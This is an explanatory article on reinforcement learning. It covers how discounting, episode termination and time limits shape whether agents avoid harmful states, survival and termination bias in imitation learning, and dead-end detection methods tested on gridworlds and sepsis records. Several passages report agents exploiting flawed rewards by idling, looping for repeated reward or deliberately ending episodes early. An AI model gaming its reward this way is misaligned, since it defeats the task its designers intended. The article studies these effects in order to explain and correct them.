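# Avoiding Harmful States and Pursuing Reward in Reinforcement Learning Agents

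## How an agent learns from reward, penalty and the end of an episode

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from the numerical rewards that follow its actions. The agent tries different actions without being shown the right one, receives rewards and penalties, and gradually shifts towards the behaviour that has brought the most reward. Researchers often test agents in games because a game has a score and an ending, and can be replayed as many times as computing power allows.

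In many of these games, the agent has to reach the things that score and avoid places that hurt it or end the game early. Outside games, avoiding harm is hard to learn by trial and error because, as Mahajan and Seymour (2026) point out in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, some mistakes prevent any further learning. A game agent can die and start again, so its mistakes are less serious, but it still needs a signal that marks dying as a mistake.

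### States, actions and return

At each step the agent observes a state (the current picture on the screen, say), picks an action, and receives a reward and a new state. Its policy is the rule that leads from states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. An episode is one run of the game, and the return is the sum of the rewards in it, with a discount factor, gamma, shrinking each reward once for every step of delay. In the convention that Mahajan and Seymour use, the return from time t is

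$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

so the next reward counts in full and the one after it counts gamma times its face value.

The discount factor, gamma, lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for using a gamma below 1. It keeps the return finite in a game that never ends, and it leads the agent to favour quick rewards over slow ones. With gamma at 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at a distance of 15 steps and 0.84 at 17. Murphy also interprets discounting as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − gamma of ending at the next step, which is important for safety. With gamma at 0.95, the agent plans as if each step had a 5% chance of being its last, however safe the game really is.

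The value function is the agent's estimate of the return to expect, either from a state, V(s), or from taking an action in a state, Q(s, a). The latter is called a Q-value.

### Two ways to learn

Q-learning works on the Q-values. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. The algorithm computes a prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the Q-value had forecast, and moves the Q-value a fraction η (the learning rate) of the way towards the outcome:

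$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

$$Q(s, a) \leftarrow Q(s, a) + \eta\,\delta$$

The term with the maximum sets the value of the new state to that of the best action available there, which lets value spread backwards from a distant goal. The first time the agent reaches the goal, only its last move gains value; on the next visit the move before that gains some too, and so on towards the start. An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value would never find out about the others, so implementations mix in random moves. In large games a neural network estimates the Q-values, and the learner often draws its training samples from a replay buffer, a store of past experience.

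Policy-gradient methods adjust θ, the parameters that fix the probability π(a | s) of each action:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_k \gamma^{k-1}\,\big(G_k - b(s_k)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$$

After an episode, this update makes each action in it more likely if the return that followed was above a baseline b, and less likely if it was below. The baseline is commonly the estimated value of the state.

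### Four things that go by the name of harm

Research on these agents uses "harm" and related words for at least four different setups, and a result about one may not apply to another.

A penalty is a negative reward added to the same total as every other reward, so enough positive reward can always offset it. In *ViZDoom*, Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues (2016) describe a simple shooting scenario in which the agent gains 101 points for killing a monster and loses 5 for a missed shot and 1 for every action, so one kill offsets the 5-point penalties for about twenty misses.

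A cost is counted separately from reward. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) has six tasks in which acts such as standing on lava, falling too far or hitting a neutral bystander add to a cost. The agent must maximise its return while keeping its expected cost under a budget, and a higher return does not raise that budget.

A terminal state ends the episode, whether by death or by success. Formally, it is a state that leads only to itself and yields a reward of 0 from then on. Death modelled this way carries no penalty of its own, but the agent loses whatever reward it would have collected later, which may be large or zero.

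Some Atari games give the player several lives, such as the five in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and losing one need not affect the score. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) report that the developers of DQN, the Q-learning system that first reached human level on a large share of Atari games, ended training episodes at each lost life but tested the agent on whole games. Machado and colleagues recommend against this, partly because it gives the agent game-specific knowledge and partly because they doubt that it helps. *Dopamine* (2018), a paper on a research framework of that name, reports gains in some of the simpler games but repeats an earlier warning that the practice hurts in others, because an agent whose episode stops at a lost life cannot learn the true consequences of losing one.

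One compromise is to let the game continue after a mistake but send the learner a terminal signal, as if the episode had ended. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) tests agents with and without this signal and concludes that their scores should not be compared directly. The same mistake can therefore have quite different consequences for two agents playing the same game, and only the training settings show this difference.

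An agent can also do harm that does not affect any signal it receives. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes tests that reward an agent for reaching a goal and keep a second, hidden score that reflects what the designers want. In one test, the hidden score drops by 5 or 10 points if the agent pushes a box into a place from which it cannot move it back, but the agent's own reward does not change. For the purposes of learning, a harmful state is one that brings a penalty, a cost or an unwanted end of the episode.

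### Running out of time

Episodes can also stop because they reach a time limit set by the researcher, regardless of the state of play. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which documents a standard software interface between agents and games, distinguishes termination, in which the agent reaches a terminal state, from truncation, in which the time limit ends an episode that could have continued.

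Termination and truncation differ only in the learner's target for the last step. After a terminal state no further reward is possible, so the learner sets the future value to 0 and its target is just the last reward, r. After a truncation the target should be r + γV(s′), where γV(s′) is the learner's discounted estimate of the reward that further play would have brought. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the agent loses no reward by crossing the line on course for a crash. If it is a truncation, the agent has reason to drive as though the race continued, which makes it slower and safer near the end.

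Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) observed both kinds of behaviour in a simulated hopping robot in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. When the time limit was part of the task and the agent could see the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward at the last moment, gaining a little distance but falling over. When training also counted the reward expected after the limit, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million.

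When an agent treats a timeout as a death, the error grows as the agent improves, because poor agents usually die before reaching the time limit. Pardo and colleagues found that in some tasks agents reached the limit more often as they improved, and that standard agents, which had kept pace until then, began to level off. Seemingly identical states could now lead either to more reward or to a sudden end with none.

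### The games

Four families of game supply much of the evidence on avoidance and reward.

Gridworlds are boards of cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time. Leike and colleagues use grids of at most ten by ten cells. By default, the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step and 50 for reaching any goal cell, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. These environments are abstract, but when an agent fails in one, there are few possible explanations.

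The Arcade Learning Environment offers dozens of Atari 2600 games, which agents generally play from the video image. The official measure is the undiscounted score, but agents usually train on the discounted return. Many also rescale the rewards. DQN kept only the sign of each reward, so losing 100 points and losing 1 point both counted as −1 in training.

Procgen is a set of 16 games, the first of which was CoinRun. A program generates new levels for each game, so researchers can train agents on some levels and test them on others. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, who designed Procgen, found in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did as well on new levels as on the training levels. Agents trained on one fixed sequence of levels looked competent but did badly once the order was random. An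 agent that dodges every hazard on a familiar level may therefore have memorised the route.

ViZDoom is a research version of the first-person shooter Doom, again played from the screen image. A scenario's designer chooses the map, the rewards and the terminal conditions, and so decides whether getting hurt carries a penalty and whether dying ends the episode. In the experiments of Kempka and colleagues, agents moved at random for the first 100,000 learning steps and still made one move in ten at random after 200,000. HASARD's tasks also run on ViZDoom.

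### The two-route game

A much smaller game makes the arithmetic easy to follow. The agent starts at a fork. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, falling into a pit incurs a penalty c, and either one ends the episode. The short route takes 4 steps, and on the fourth the agent falls into the pit with probability 0.1 and otherwise reaches the goal. The long route takes 12 steps and is safe. The agent may also jump into the pit on its first move. Gamma is 0.95.

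In the base case, c is 0. A reward on the fourth step is discounted three times, so the short route has a return of 0.95³ × 0.9 = 0.772. The long route has a return of 0.95¹¹ = 0.569.

| Choice | Steps | Chance of falling | Return with c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 4 | 0.1 | 0.772 |
| Long route | 12 | 0 | 0.569 |
| Jump at once | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that maximises return takes the short route and accepts the pit. Falling costs it only the goal it would have reached, and at odds of one in ten that comes to 0.086. Walking round costs 0.289 in delay. On Murphy's reading of gamma, the eight extra steps carry a 34% chance that the episode ends before the agent arrives, which makes the pit look like the lesser danger. (Jumping at once becomes attractive only if the steps themselves carry rewards or penalties.)

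The choice looks wrong when judged by success rate, the share of episodes that an agent wins or survives, which is 90% on the short route and 100% on the long one. Raising gamma above about 0.987 reverses the preference without any change to the pit. A large enough c also reverses it. Pardo and colleagues built a similar game, in which a driver stuck in a queue can wait safely or overtake with a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. A crash in that game also carries no penalty beyond the lost reward, and the best choice depends on how much time remains.

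How much an agent learns from a fall depends on what it already expects. For an agent that has mastered the short route under Q-learning, the last step has a value of 0.9, so reaching the goal gives a prediction error of +0.1 and a fall with no penalty gives −0.9. For a beginner that has never reached the goal and whose Q-values are all 0, the same fall gives an error of 0, and the agent learns nothing about the pit. A penalty would add −c to the error from a fall for either agent. In the base case, which has no penalty, an agent must therefore learn something about the goal before it can learn to avoid the pit. This does not fit well with the common intuition that agents learn to survive first and to score later, though a toy game without a penalty can hardly settle the question.

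The remaining questions are what determines how much score an agent will give up for safety, and how that tradeoff changes as the agent goes from losing almost every episode to winning almost every one.

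## How ending the episode rewards or punishes the agent

An agent can learn to avoid dying in a game that never penalises death. A terminal state has a value of 0, so dying is a loss when future rewards are positive. If future rewards are negative, the agent does better by ending the episode, whether it wins or dies. The sign of the ordinary rewards can therefore make an agent look cautious or reckless even if its designer intended neither.

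### Paying the agent for each step

In the two-route game, a small change is enough to show this. Suppose every step also pays a fixed amount b. An episode of N steps then gains

$$b\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{N-1}) = b\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}$$

With gamma at 0.95, that comes to 3.71b on the short route and 9.19b on the long one. If the game has no time limit, an agent that idles at the fork forever gains 20b.

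| b per step | Short route | Long route | Jump at once | Idle for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.34 | −2.19 | −0.30 | −6.00 |
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.04 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| +0.1 | 1.14 | 1.49 | 0.10 | 2.00 |

At b = +0.1, the long route returns 1.49 and the short one 1.14. The bonus favours the long route because it is long, and would favour a 12-step route ending in a pit just as much, so the preference only looks like caution. Idling returns 2.0, so the long route is not the best policy here. It is the best policy only when b is between about 0.037 and 0.053. Above that range, staying in the game is worth more than reaching the goal.

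At b = −0.3, every choice has a negative return. The agent does best by jumping into the pit on the first move, which returns −0.30, compared with −0.34 for the short route.

Adding the same constant b to every reward can change which policy is best, because in an ordinary game the rewards stop at the terminal state and the agent's policy affects when that happens. The ranking of policies stays the same if they all produce episodes of the same length N. It would also stay the same if the agent kept receiving the constant after the episode ended. Every policy's return would then rise by b/(1 − γ), which is 2.0 when b is 0.1, and the short route would again have the higher return, 2.77 against 2.57.

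In *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, Kobayashi (2023) subtracted 10 from every reward in a task where the agent has to balance a simulated double pendulum. The original rewards are normally positive and at most 10 per step, so none remained positive. With the terminal value left at 0, two learning algorithms each scored about 36 on the original scale, or roughly four steps' worth of reward. The same algorithms had averaged 5,501 and 8,662 with the original rewards.

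Kobayashi attributes this to poor estimation and holds that, in theory, the offset leaves the best policy unchanged. That need not hold when falling ends the episode. If balancing loses a little reward on every step and falling stops the losses, a quick fall may well be the best policy under the altered rewards, in which case the agents had found it.

### Survival bias and termination bias

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) calls the two distortions survival bias and termination bias. Survival bias is the tendency to prolong an episode instead of completing the task, because each further step brings positive reward. Termination bias is the tendency to end an episode as quickly as possible, even by failing, because each further step brings negative reward.

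In adversarial imitation learning, the agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of a given reward. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert rather than the agent, and the agent's reward rises with D. Two common reward formulas are −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative. When the terminal state has a value of 0, the first can encourage the agent to prolong the episode and the second can encourage it to end the episode early, even if the expert did neither.

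*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows the effect of the positive formula in an example with three states. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An agent could instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal, collecting the reward for the first move twice. With gamma at 0.99, this detour earns less than the expert's path only if the reward for the first move is less than about 2% of the reward for the final move. In the paper's example, a fully trained discriminator would make it about 63%, so the agent earns more by taking the detour.

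Jena and colleagues reach a similar result for paths of any length. They assume an ideal discriminator that gives a fixed reward for each expert move and 0 for any other. An agent that alternates forever between an expert move and a wrong one then gets at least as much reward as one that finishes whenever γ ≥ 1 − γ², or γ is above about 0.618. The values used in practice are nearly always much higher.

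The same bias can make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with one that returned 0.5 for every move and so carried no information about the expert. They used it to train an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. The agent received the same positive reward at every step but still scored about 1,000 points, roughly a third of the expert's score. An agent trained to copy the expert's moves directly scored lower. Hopper mostly requires staying upright, so an agent can learn much of the task from a constant reward for surviving.

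*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave et al., 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes two that test this. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until ten steps have passed, or end the episode early by moving to a third state. The agent should keep going in EarlyTerm+, where the reward is +1 in every state, and end the episode early in EarlyTerm−, where it is −1 in every state.

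Two of three public implementations of GAIL, a widely used adversarial imitation algorithm, matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random play on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. Each was run with 15 random seeds. A researcher who ran only the test on which an implementation did well would have concluded that it imitates perfectly.

A method that learns from comparisons between pairs of recorded clips performed erratically on both tests. It compared clips of equal length, which hid that some choices ended the episode early, so every clip earned the same reward. The agent kept its random initial reward estimates, which sometimes happened to produce expert play.

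### Three repairs

Kostrikov and colleagues change the zero itself. They add an explicit absorbing state after the end of each episode, flag it with an extra input, and let the discriminator give it a reward z, as it would any other state. If the last step earns r, the return from that step becomes

$$r + (\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots)\,z$$

so an ending can be worth more or less than 0, depending on whether the expert's episodes end that way too. They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push a block. With the always-positive reward and no repair, the agent failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations. With the repair, it learned quickly. The infinite sum has a simple closed form, γz/(1 − γ), but using that directly made training much less stable.

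A single absorbing state represents good and bad endings the same way. Jena and colleagues tested this on five gridworld tasks. Empty and DoorKey end only at the goal. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. RedBlueDoors ends when the blue door opens, even if the agent has skipped the red one, and DistShift ends at either the goal or lava. The table gives the success rates.

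| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Learned reward for the absorbing state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

On GoToDoor, the absorbing-state repair scored 0.26, about what an agent would get by opening a door at random. The always-positive reward failed on every task, and its episodes ran until the time limit.

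Jena and colleagues proposed the neutral reward in the last row, log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for moves that resemble the expert's and negative for the rest. An agent that loops now loses about as much on the wrong move as it gains on the right one, and an agent that ends the episode with a wrong move receives a negative reward for that move. With an ideal discriminator, neither looping nor quitting can yield more reward than following the expert's path.

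Real discriminators are not ideal, and Kostrikov and colleagues had already found a problem with this formula in an earlier algorithm. Early in training the agent plays badly, so the discriminator easily identifies its moves and nearly all the rewards are negative. The agent therefore commonly learns to end episodes early before it has learned to imitate anything. A reward that can be positive or negative is free of bias toward ending or continuing episodes only once the agent is good enough to earn both kinds.

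The experiments do not settle the disagreement. Jena and colleagues used three seeds with 20 test episodes each, so the gap between 0.97 and 0.93 on GoToDoor is about two episodes in sixty. They also tested their own version of the absorbing-state method, which learned only from fresh experience, whereas the original used a replay buffer. The failure of the always-positive reward is much too large for the small sample to explain, but the ranking of the other three is less certain.

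Kobayashi proposes a third repair for ordinary reinforcement learning, where the designer supplies the rewards. In place of the usual terminal target of r alone, the learner uses

$$y = r + \gamma V(s') - U, \qquad U \ge 0$$

where V(s′) is the learner's own estimate for the final state, as if play continued. The deduction U places an ending below that estimate whatever the sign of the rewards. It shrinks when values around the ending have settled, so that a stable success does not keep driving the agent to explore elsewhere.

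On the pendulum with negative rewards, the scores rose from about 36 to 6,020 with one algorithm and 8,132 with the other. Kobayashi also used a real robot, a chain of five actuators hanging from a bar, which had to swing in a coordinated way without drawing too much current. The rewards were negative, and excess current ended the episode. With a terminal value of 0, the agent learned to trip the current limit as fast as possible. Only the agent with lowered terminal values learned to swing, although each method had just three trials.

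The deduction is a heuristic, and it applies to successes as well as failures. In one version of Reacher, where an arm moves to a target, the repaired agent scored −11.4 and the ordinary one scored −8.6, a difference Kobayashi attributes to excessive exploration. The simulations also counted timeouts as endings. Ignoring termination without the deduction worked nearly as well in several tests of one algorithm but failed badly with the other. A designer who knows which endings are failures can penalize them explicitly.

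### Whether survival and reward point the same way

One argument holds that no special treatment of death is needed because a good reward-maximiser will avoid it anyway. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, make it for agents that an outside observer can stop, such as a driving program with a passenger who may take over. Each action adds a hidden cost to a running total C, and the probability that the observer stops the episode at step h is

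$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C_h - \beta)}}$$

where β sets how tolerant the observer is. The agent never sees the costs, only the interruptions. Avoiding termination and maximising reward may look like conflicting goals, but Tennenholtz and colleagues write that "they are, in fact, aligned", since an agent that survives longer can collect more.

In their model, every reward lies between 0 and 1 and a stopped agent receives 0, so an interruption can never raise the return. But EarlyTerm− has negative rewards, so the agent gains by stopping.

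Games in which finishing is the goal are a harder case, even without negative rewards. The two-route game with b = 0 fits the assumed range, yet an agent that avoided every ending would idle at the fork and earn nothing. The argument concerns being stopped by an observer, which is arguably different from reaching the goal. But the pit is an unwanted ending too, and the best policy accepts a 10% chance of it to save eight steps. The conflict is clearer in the default gridworlds of Leike and colleagues, where an agent that never finished would collect 100 penalties of −1 and miss the 50 points at the goal. Survival helps an agent to the extent that there is reward left to collect, and an agent can earn more by taking a fast, slightly dangerous route than by surviving longer.

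Even when avoiding harmful states and pursuing reward call for the same behaviour, an agent may fail to learn it. Tennenholtz and colleagues built a driving game in which the agent earned reward for overtaking, while a simulated passenger disliked it when the car collected coins. A standard policy-gradient agent scored 5.3, and adding a fixed penalty for being stopped raised this to 5.9. Their own method scored 8.7. It estimates the hidden costs and uses the estimated chance of surviving each step as the discount factor. Like Murphy, it treats discounting as a risk that the episode will end, but it lets the agent's behaviour change that risk.

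They also tried the method on simplified Atari games. The extra penalty raised the new method's score from 9.7 to 11.8 in Space Invaders but lowered it from 8.2 to 5.1 in Breakout. They invented the costs in these games, such as one for keeping the paddle at the side of the screen, so the results concern an observer's hidden preferences more than ordinary deaths.

### Spare lives

Treating a lost life as the end of an episode gives the learner the same zero for future reward, even though the real game continues. If the two-route game has a spare life, an agent that falls once returns to the fork. With gamma at 0.99, the long, safe route is the better choice on the last life, with a return of 0.90 against 0.87 for the short route. With a spare life, the agent should try the short route first and switch to the long one if it falls, for a return of 0.96. An agent trained to treat the first fall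 as final never learns that the second life has any value, so it takes the long route from the start and gets 0.90. Both agents always reach the goal, but the more cautious one takes longer on average.

This is the problem that *Dopamine* warns about. The false ending may still help in some games, because it immediately signals a loss that would otherwise show up only much later. Researchers were still using both settings in 2024. The false ending makes the agent more careful with its lives in games where the rewards still to come are positive, but gives it a reason to lose one deliberately where they are negative.

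### Survival under the wrong rewards

The agents in the examples so far learn by playing. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try an action to see what happens. Many offline algorithms are therefore pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to actions that are rare or absent in the data. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this pessimism can keep an agent alive even when its rewards are wrong.

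Pessimism has much the same effect as a constraint. The agent maximises whatever reward the data contain, but only among policies that keep it, over the long run, in situations the recordings cover. Li and colleagues call this pull towards familiar situations a survival instinct. It protects the agent only if the recordings have a suitable structure. Many datasets do, because bad play ends early and the longest recordings are the good ones, a pattern Li and colleagues call a length bias.

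In a small gridworld example, the agent must reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings ended as soon as the agent touched the lava, while the key was an absorbing state where the agent could remain forever. Replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1 produced the same policy in all three cases, and that policy reached the key. An agent that only copied the recorded moves failed.

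Li and colleagues then trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. The table shows how many steps, out of a possible 1,000, Hopper agents stayed up when trained with ATAC, one of the two algorithms proven to be pessimistic.

| Recordings | Length in the data | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 22 | 79 | 567 | 714 | 553 | 959 |
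| Medium play | 457 | 808 | 840 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Mixed play | 197 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 905 | 909 | 910 |

Agents trained on recordings of medium play with wrong rewards stayed up for almost the whole episode, longer than agents trained with the true reward and more than twice as long as the agent in the recordings. With the same wrong rewards, agents trained with IQL, a less pessimistic algorithm, stayed up for only 539 to 631 steps, close to the 541 steps of an agent that copied the data.

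The recordings for the wrong-reward agents differed in that Li and colleagues had removed the moments when the robot fell. A terminal state behaves as an absorbing state, so an agent could otherwise have stayed within familiar data forever by lying on the ground. Removing the falls makes little difference on medium play, where agents with the true reward lasted 808 steps with the falls and 840 without them. On random play, it accounts for much of the effect, taking agents with the true reward from 79 steps to 567. The "instinct" therefore depends partly on a person's choice of which endings the agent sees.

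Staying up does not guarantee a good score. On mixed play, agents with wrong rewards stayed up for about 900 steps but generally scored below agents with the true reward, because the recordings contained many ways to survive and only some of them were fast. In HalfCheetah, a running task, every recording lasts exactly 1,000 steps, so there was no length bias to exploit, and agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded play. These agents can survive without learning to score, but they learn from data that someone else has already collected and cut. Their results therefore give no evidence about whether an agent playing for itself would learn to survive or to score first.

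The same mechanism can also favour finishing the task. In 15 robot-arm tasks, Li and colleagues marked success as a terminal state and cut off failures after 500 steps. Success then counted as a state where the agent could stay forever. When given wrong rewards, the two provably pessimistic algorithms generally completed the tasks about as often as, or more often than, agents that copied the data. If success had not been marked as terminal, every recording would have run for 500 steps, and the data would not in general have favoured success.

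## Dead ends and the size of penalty needed to avoid them

Suppose a character in a platform game walks off a ledge above a deep pit. The agent can keep pressing buttons during the fall, but nothing it presses changes the outcome, and the penalty arrives only when the character lands. If the agent makes fifteen decisions a second and the fall lasts a little under three seconds, the penalty comes 40 steps after the last decision that mattered.

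This delay makes the penalty hard to trace to its cause. If all Q-values start at 0 and the controller has five buttons, a Q-learning agent still values a falling state at 0 until it has tried all five there, because only the value of the best action passes back to the previous state. A learner that updates once per step, in order of play, therefore needs at least 201 falls before any of the penalty reaches the decision on the ledge. A replay buffer reduces this number, because the learner can reuse old falls. A policy-gradient learner can make the step off the ledge less likely after a single fall, but at first it also makes every button press on the way down less likely, even though those presses had no effect.

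### Dead ends and viable states

Every state in that fall is a dead end. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a dead end as a state from which a bad outcome follows with probability 1, whatever the agent does next. A terminal state ends the episode, but in a dead end the agent still has to pick actions, often for an unpredictable number of steps.

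A state can also be risky without being a dead end. Just before the last step of the short route in the two-route game, the agent has a 10% chance of falling into the pit and a 90% chance of reaching the goal.

Fatemi and colleagues also define a rescue state, from which the agent can reach a good outcome with probability 1 if it chooses correctly. The definitions are asymmetric because an agent can leave a rescue state by choosing badly but cannot leave a dead end whatever it does.

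Viability theory, which comes from the mathematics of control, defines the same boundary by the states that are still safe. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses the theory's central object, the viability kernel, which is the set of states from which an agent can avoid failure forever. An agent that leaves the kernel fails within a finite time. In a game without chance, the states outside the kernel where the agent has not yet failed are exactly the dead ends. The agent therefore needs a rule that keeps it inside the kernel, because a rule that forbids only the failure states still lets it enter a dead end.

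When outcomes are random, some states are neither dead ends nor viable. At the last step of the short route, for example, the agent can survive, but no action guarantees that it will. The fork is viable because the agent can still take the long route.

### Learning where the dead ends are

Few designers can list a game's dead ends in advance. Dead-end discovery, a method from Fatemi and colleagues, learns them from recorded outcomes by setting up a second decision problem alongside the original. This second problem has the same states, actions and transition probabilities, but the reward is −1 for reaching a bad terminal state and 0 for every other step. The discount factor, gamma, is 1.

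An episode in this second problem can return only −1 or 0. A policy's average return is therefore the negative of its probability of ending badly, and the best policy is the one least likely to end badly. If Q_D(s, a) is the optimal value of taking action a in state s, then −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest possible probability of a bad ending after that action. Fatemi and colleagues show that this probability is the sum of three parts: the chance that the action leads directly to a dead end, the chance that it leads directly to a bad terminal state, and the chance that it leads to some other state but the episode ends badly even under the best policy.

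Every path from a dead end incurs the −1 penalty exactly once, so every action there has a value of −1. Conversely, if every action in a state has a value of −1, then every path from that state must incur the penalty, because a single path that avoided it would raise the average.

This result depends on the lack of discounting. With gamma at 0.95, a state 40 steps from the bottom of the pit would be worth about −0.13, the same as a state with a 13% chance of immediate death. Without discounting, the top of the fall is worth −1, the same as the bottom.

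The values then limit what a policy may do:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

The right-hand side is the best remaining chance of a good outcome. If an action has an 80% chance of leading to a dead end or straight to death, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. If that chance is 100%, the policy may never choose it. Fatemi and three other colleagues introduced this kind of condition in 2019 for agents that explore.

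The cap may reduce risk only slightly. At the fork of the two-route game, jumping into the pit has a Q_D of −1 and a cap of 0, while the short route has a Q_D of −0.1 and a cap of 0.9. An agent that takes the short route 90% of the time and the long route otherwise obeys the rule and still falls in 9% of episodes, compared with 10% for an agent with no rule. In some states no policy can satisfy all the caps, because they add up to less than 1. If an agent has two actions, each with a 60% risk, the caps add up to 0.8, and in a dead end they are all 0. The rule is most useful one step before a dead end, when some actions lead into it and others do not.

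Fatemi and colleagues tested the idea in LifeGate, a gridworld with "life gates" and "death gates" at its edges. The agent can move in four directions or stay put. In ordinary cells, it drifts right with probability 0.4 regardless of the action it chooses. In dead-end cells, its actions have no effect, and it moves right with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays put until it reaches a death gate. The agent observes only its coordinates, so it can't see which cells are dead ends.

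Q-learning recovered the map fairly well. Fatemi and colleagues stopped training before the values had converged, and apart from a few errors, only the dead-end cells had a value of −1. A threshold of −0.7 separated most dead-end cells from the others, and a threshold of −0.2 gave an early warning. A second problem, which gives a reward of +1 for a good ending and 0 otherwise, provided another check, since its value is 0 in any dead end.

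Learning what to avoid can be a much smaller problem than learning what to do. In a table-based learner that starts every value at −1, the cap requires exact values only for actions that lead to certain disaster. A dead end leads only to other dead ends or to death, so those values do not depend on the rest of the game. This learner would not need the 201 falls of the platform example, because it would treat every state as doomed until it found a way out, including safe states it had not yet explored. This gives the survive-first intuition some theoretical support, but only for a learner with a separate, pessimistic estimate of harm, which ordinary game agents do not have.

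The main test used hospital records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. Fatemi and colleagues trained neural networks on 44 measurements and 25 treatment combinations, in four-hour steps. Their stricter warning level flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients 24 hours before they died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. These flags can't be verified against known dead ends, as they can on LifeGate's map, because nobody can go back and try the other treatments. Fatemi and colleagues also did not check the flags against another hospital's data or with clinicians.

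### Earlier warnings

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) introduces DistDeD, a method that estimates the whole distribution of outcomes for each action. It uses the average of the worst outcomes, because an average over all of them can hide a rare disaster. In LifeGate, this was the average of the worst tenth. DistDeD also adds a training term that keeps the estimated values low for actions missing from the data.

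Killian and colleagues trained DistDeD and the older method on a million random moves, then ran two deliberately poor policies through the dead-end region 10,000 times. DistDeD raised its alarm three steps earlier on average. To limit false alarms, they had set the alarm level at −0.15 for the older method and −0.5 for DistDeD, so some of the three-step difference may come from the choice of levels.

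The exact values for the two-route game show what the change does.

| Choice at the fork | Average outcome | Cap | Worst-tenth outcome | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | −0.1 | 0.9 | −1 | 0 |
| Long route | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Jump at once | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The worst tenth of outcomes on the short route are all falls, so the route gets the same score as jumping. A 5% risk would score −0.5. The new measure is bound to give earlier warnings, but it no longer distinguishes a dead end from a state with a 10% risk. That may be a good trade-off in intensive care, but in a game where every route to the goal carries some risk, the measure could rule out all of them.

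Killian and colleagues compared the methods on records of 6,188 sepsis patients, using the area under the curve, which covers all alarm levels and so avoids having to choose one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of patients who died from those who survived. The old method scored 0.663 and the new one 0.791. Adding only the restraint on unfamiliar actions to the old method gave 0.769, and using only the distribution gave 0.774, so either change alone produced most of the gain.

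### Overriding actions that lead to dead ends

A warning helps a playing agent only if it leads to a different action. In *Recovery RL*, an earlier method, a second policy takes over when the agent's chosen action is estimated to be too dangerous. The estimate assumes that the agent's ordinary policy will continue afterwards. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that this makes the method far too cautious early on. They compare it to a learner driver who keeps running off narrow roads, concludes that narrow roads are dangerous, and never practises on them again.

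In Zhang and colleagues' own method, DEA-RRL, an action counts as unsafe only if even the best available recovery policy would probably fail after it, which is close to the definition of a dead end. They prove that in a deterministic environment, with a perfect safety estimate, a suitable cut-off keeps the agent out of dead ends altogether. If failure follows within H steps of entering a dead end, a cut-off of gamma to the power H is enough, where gamma is the discount used for safety.

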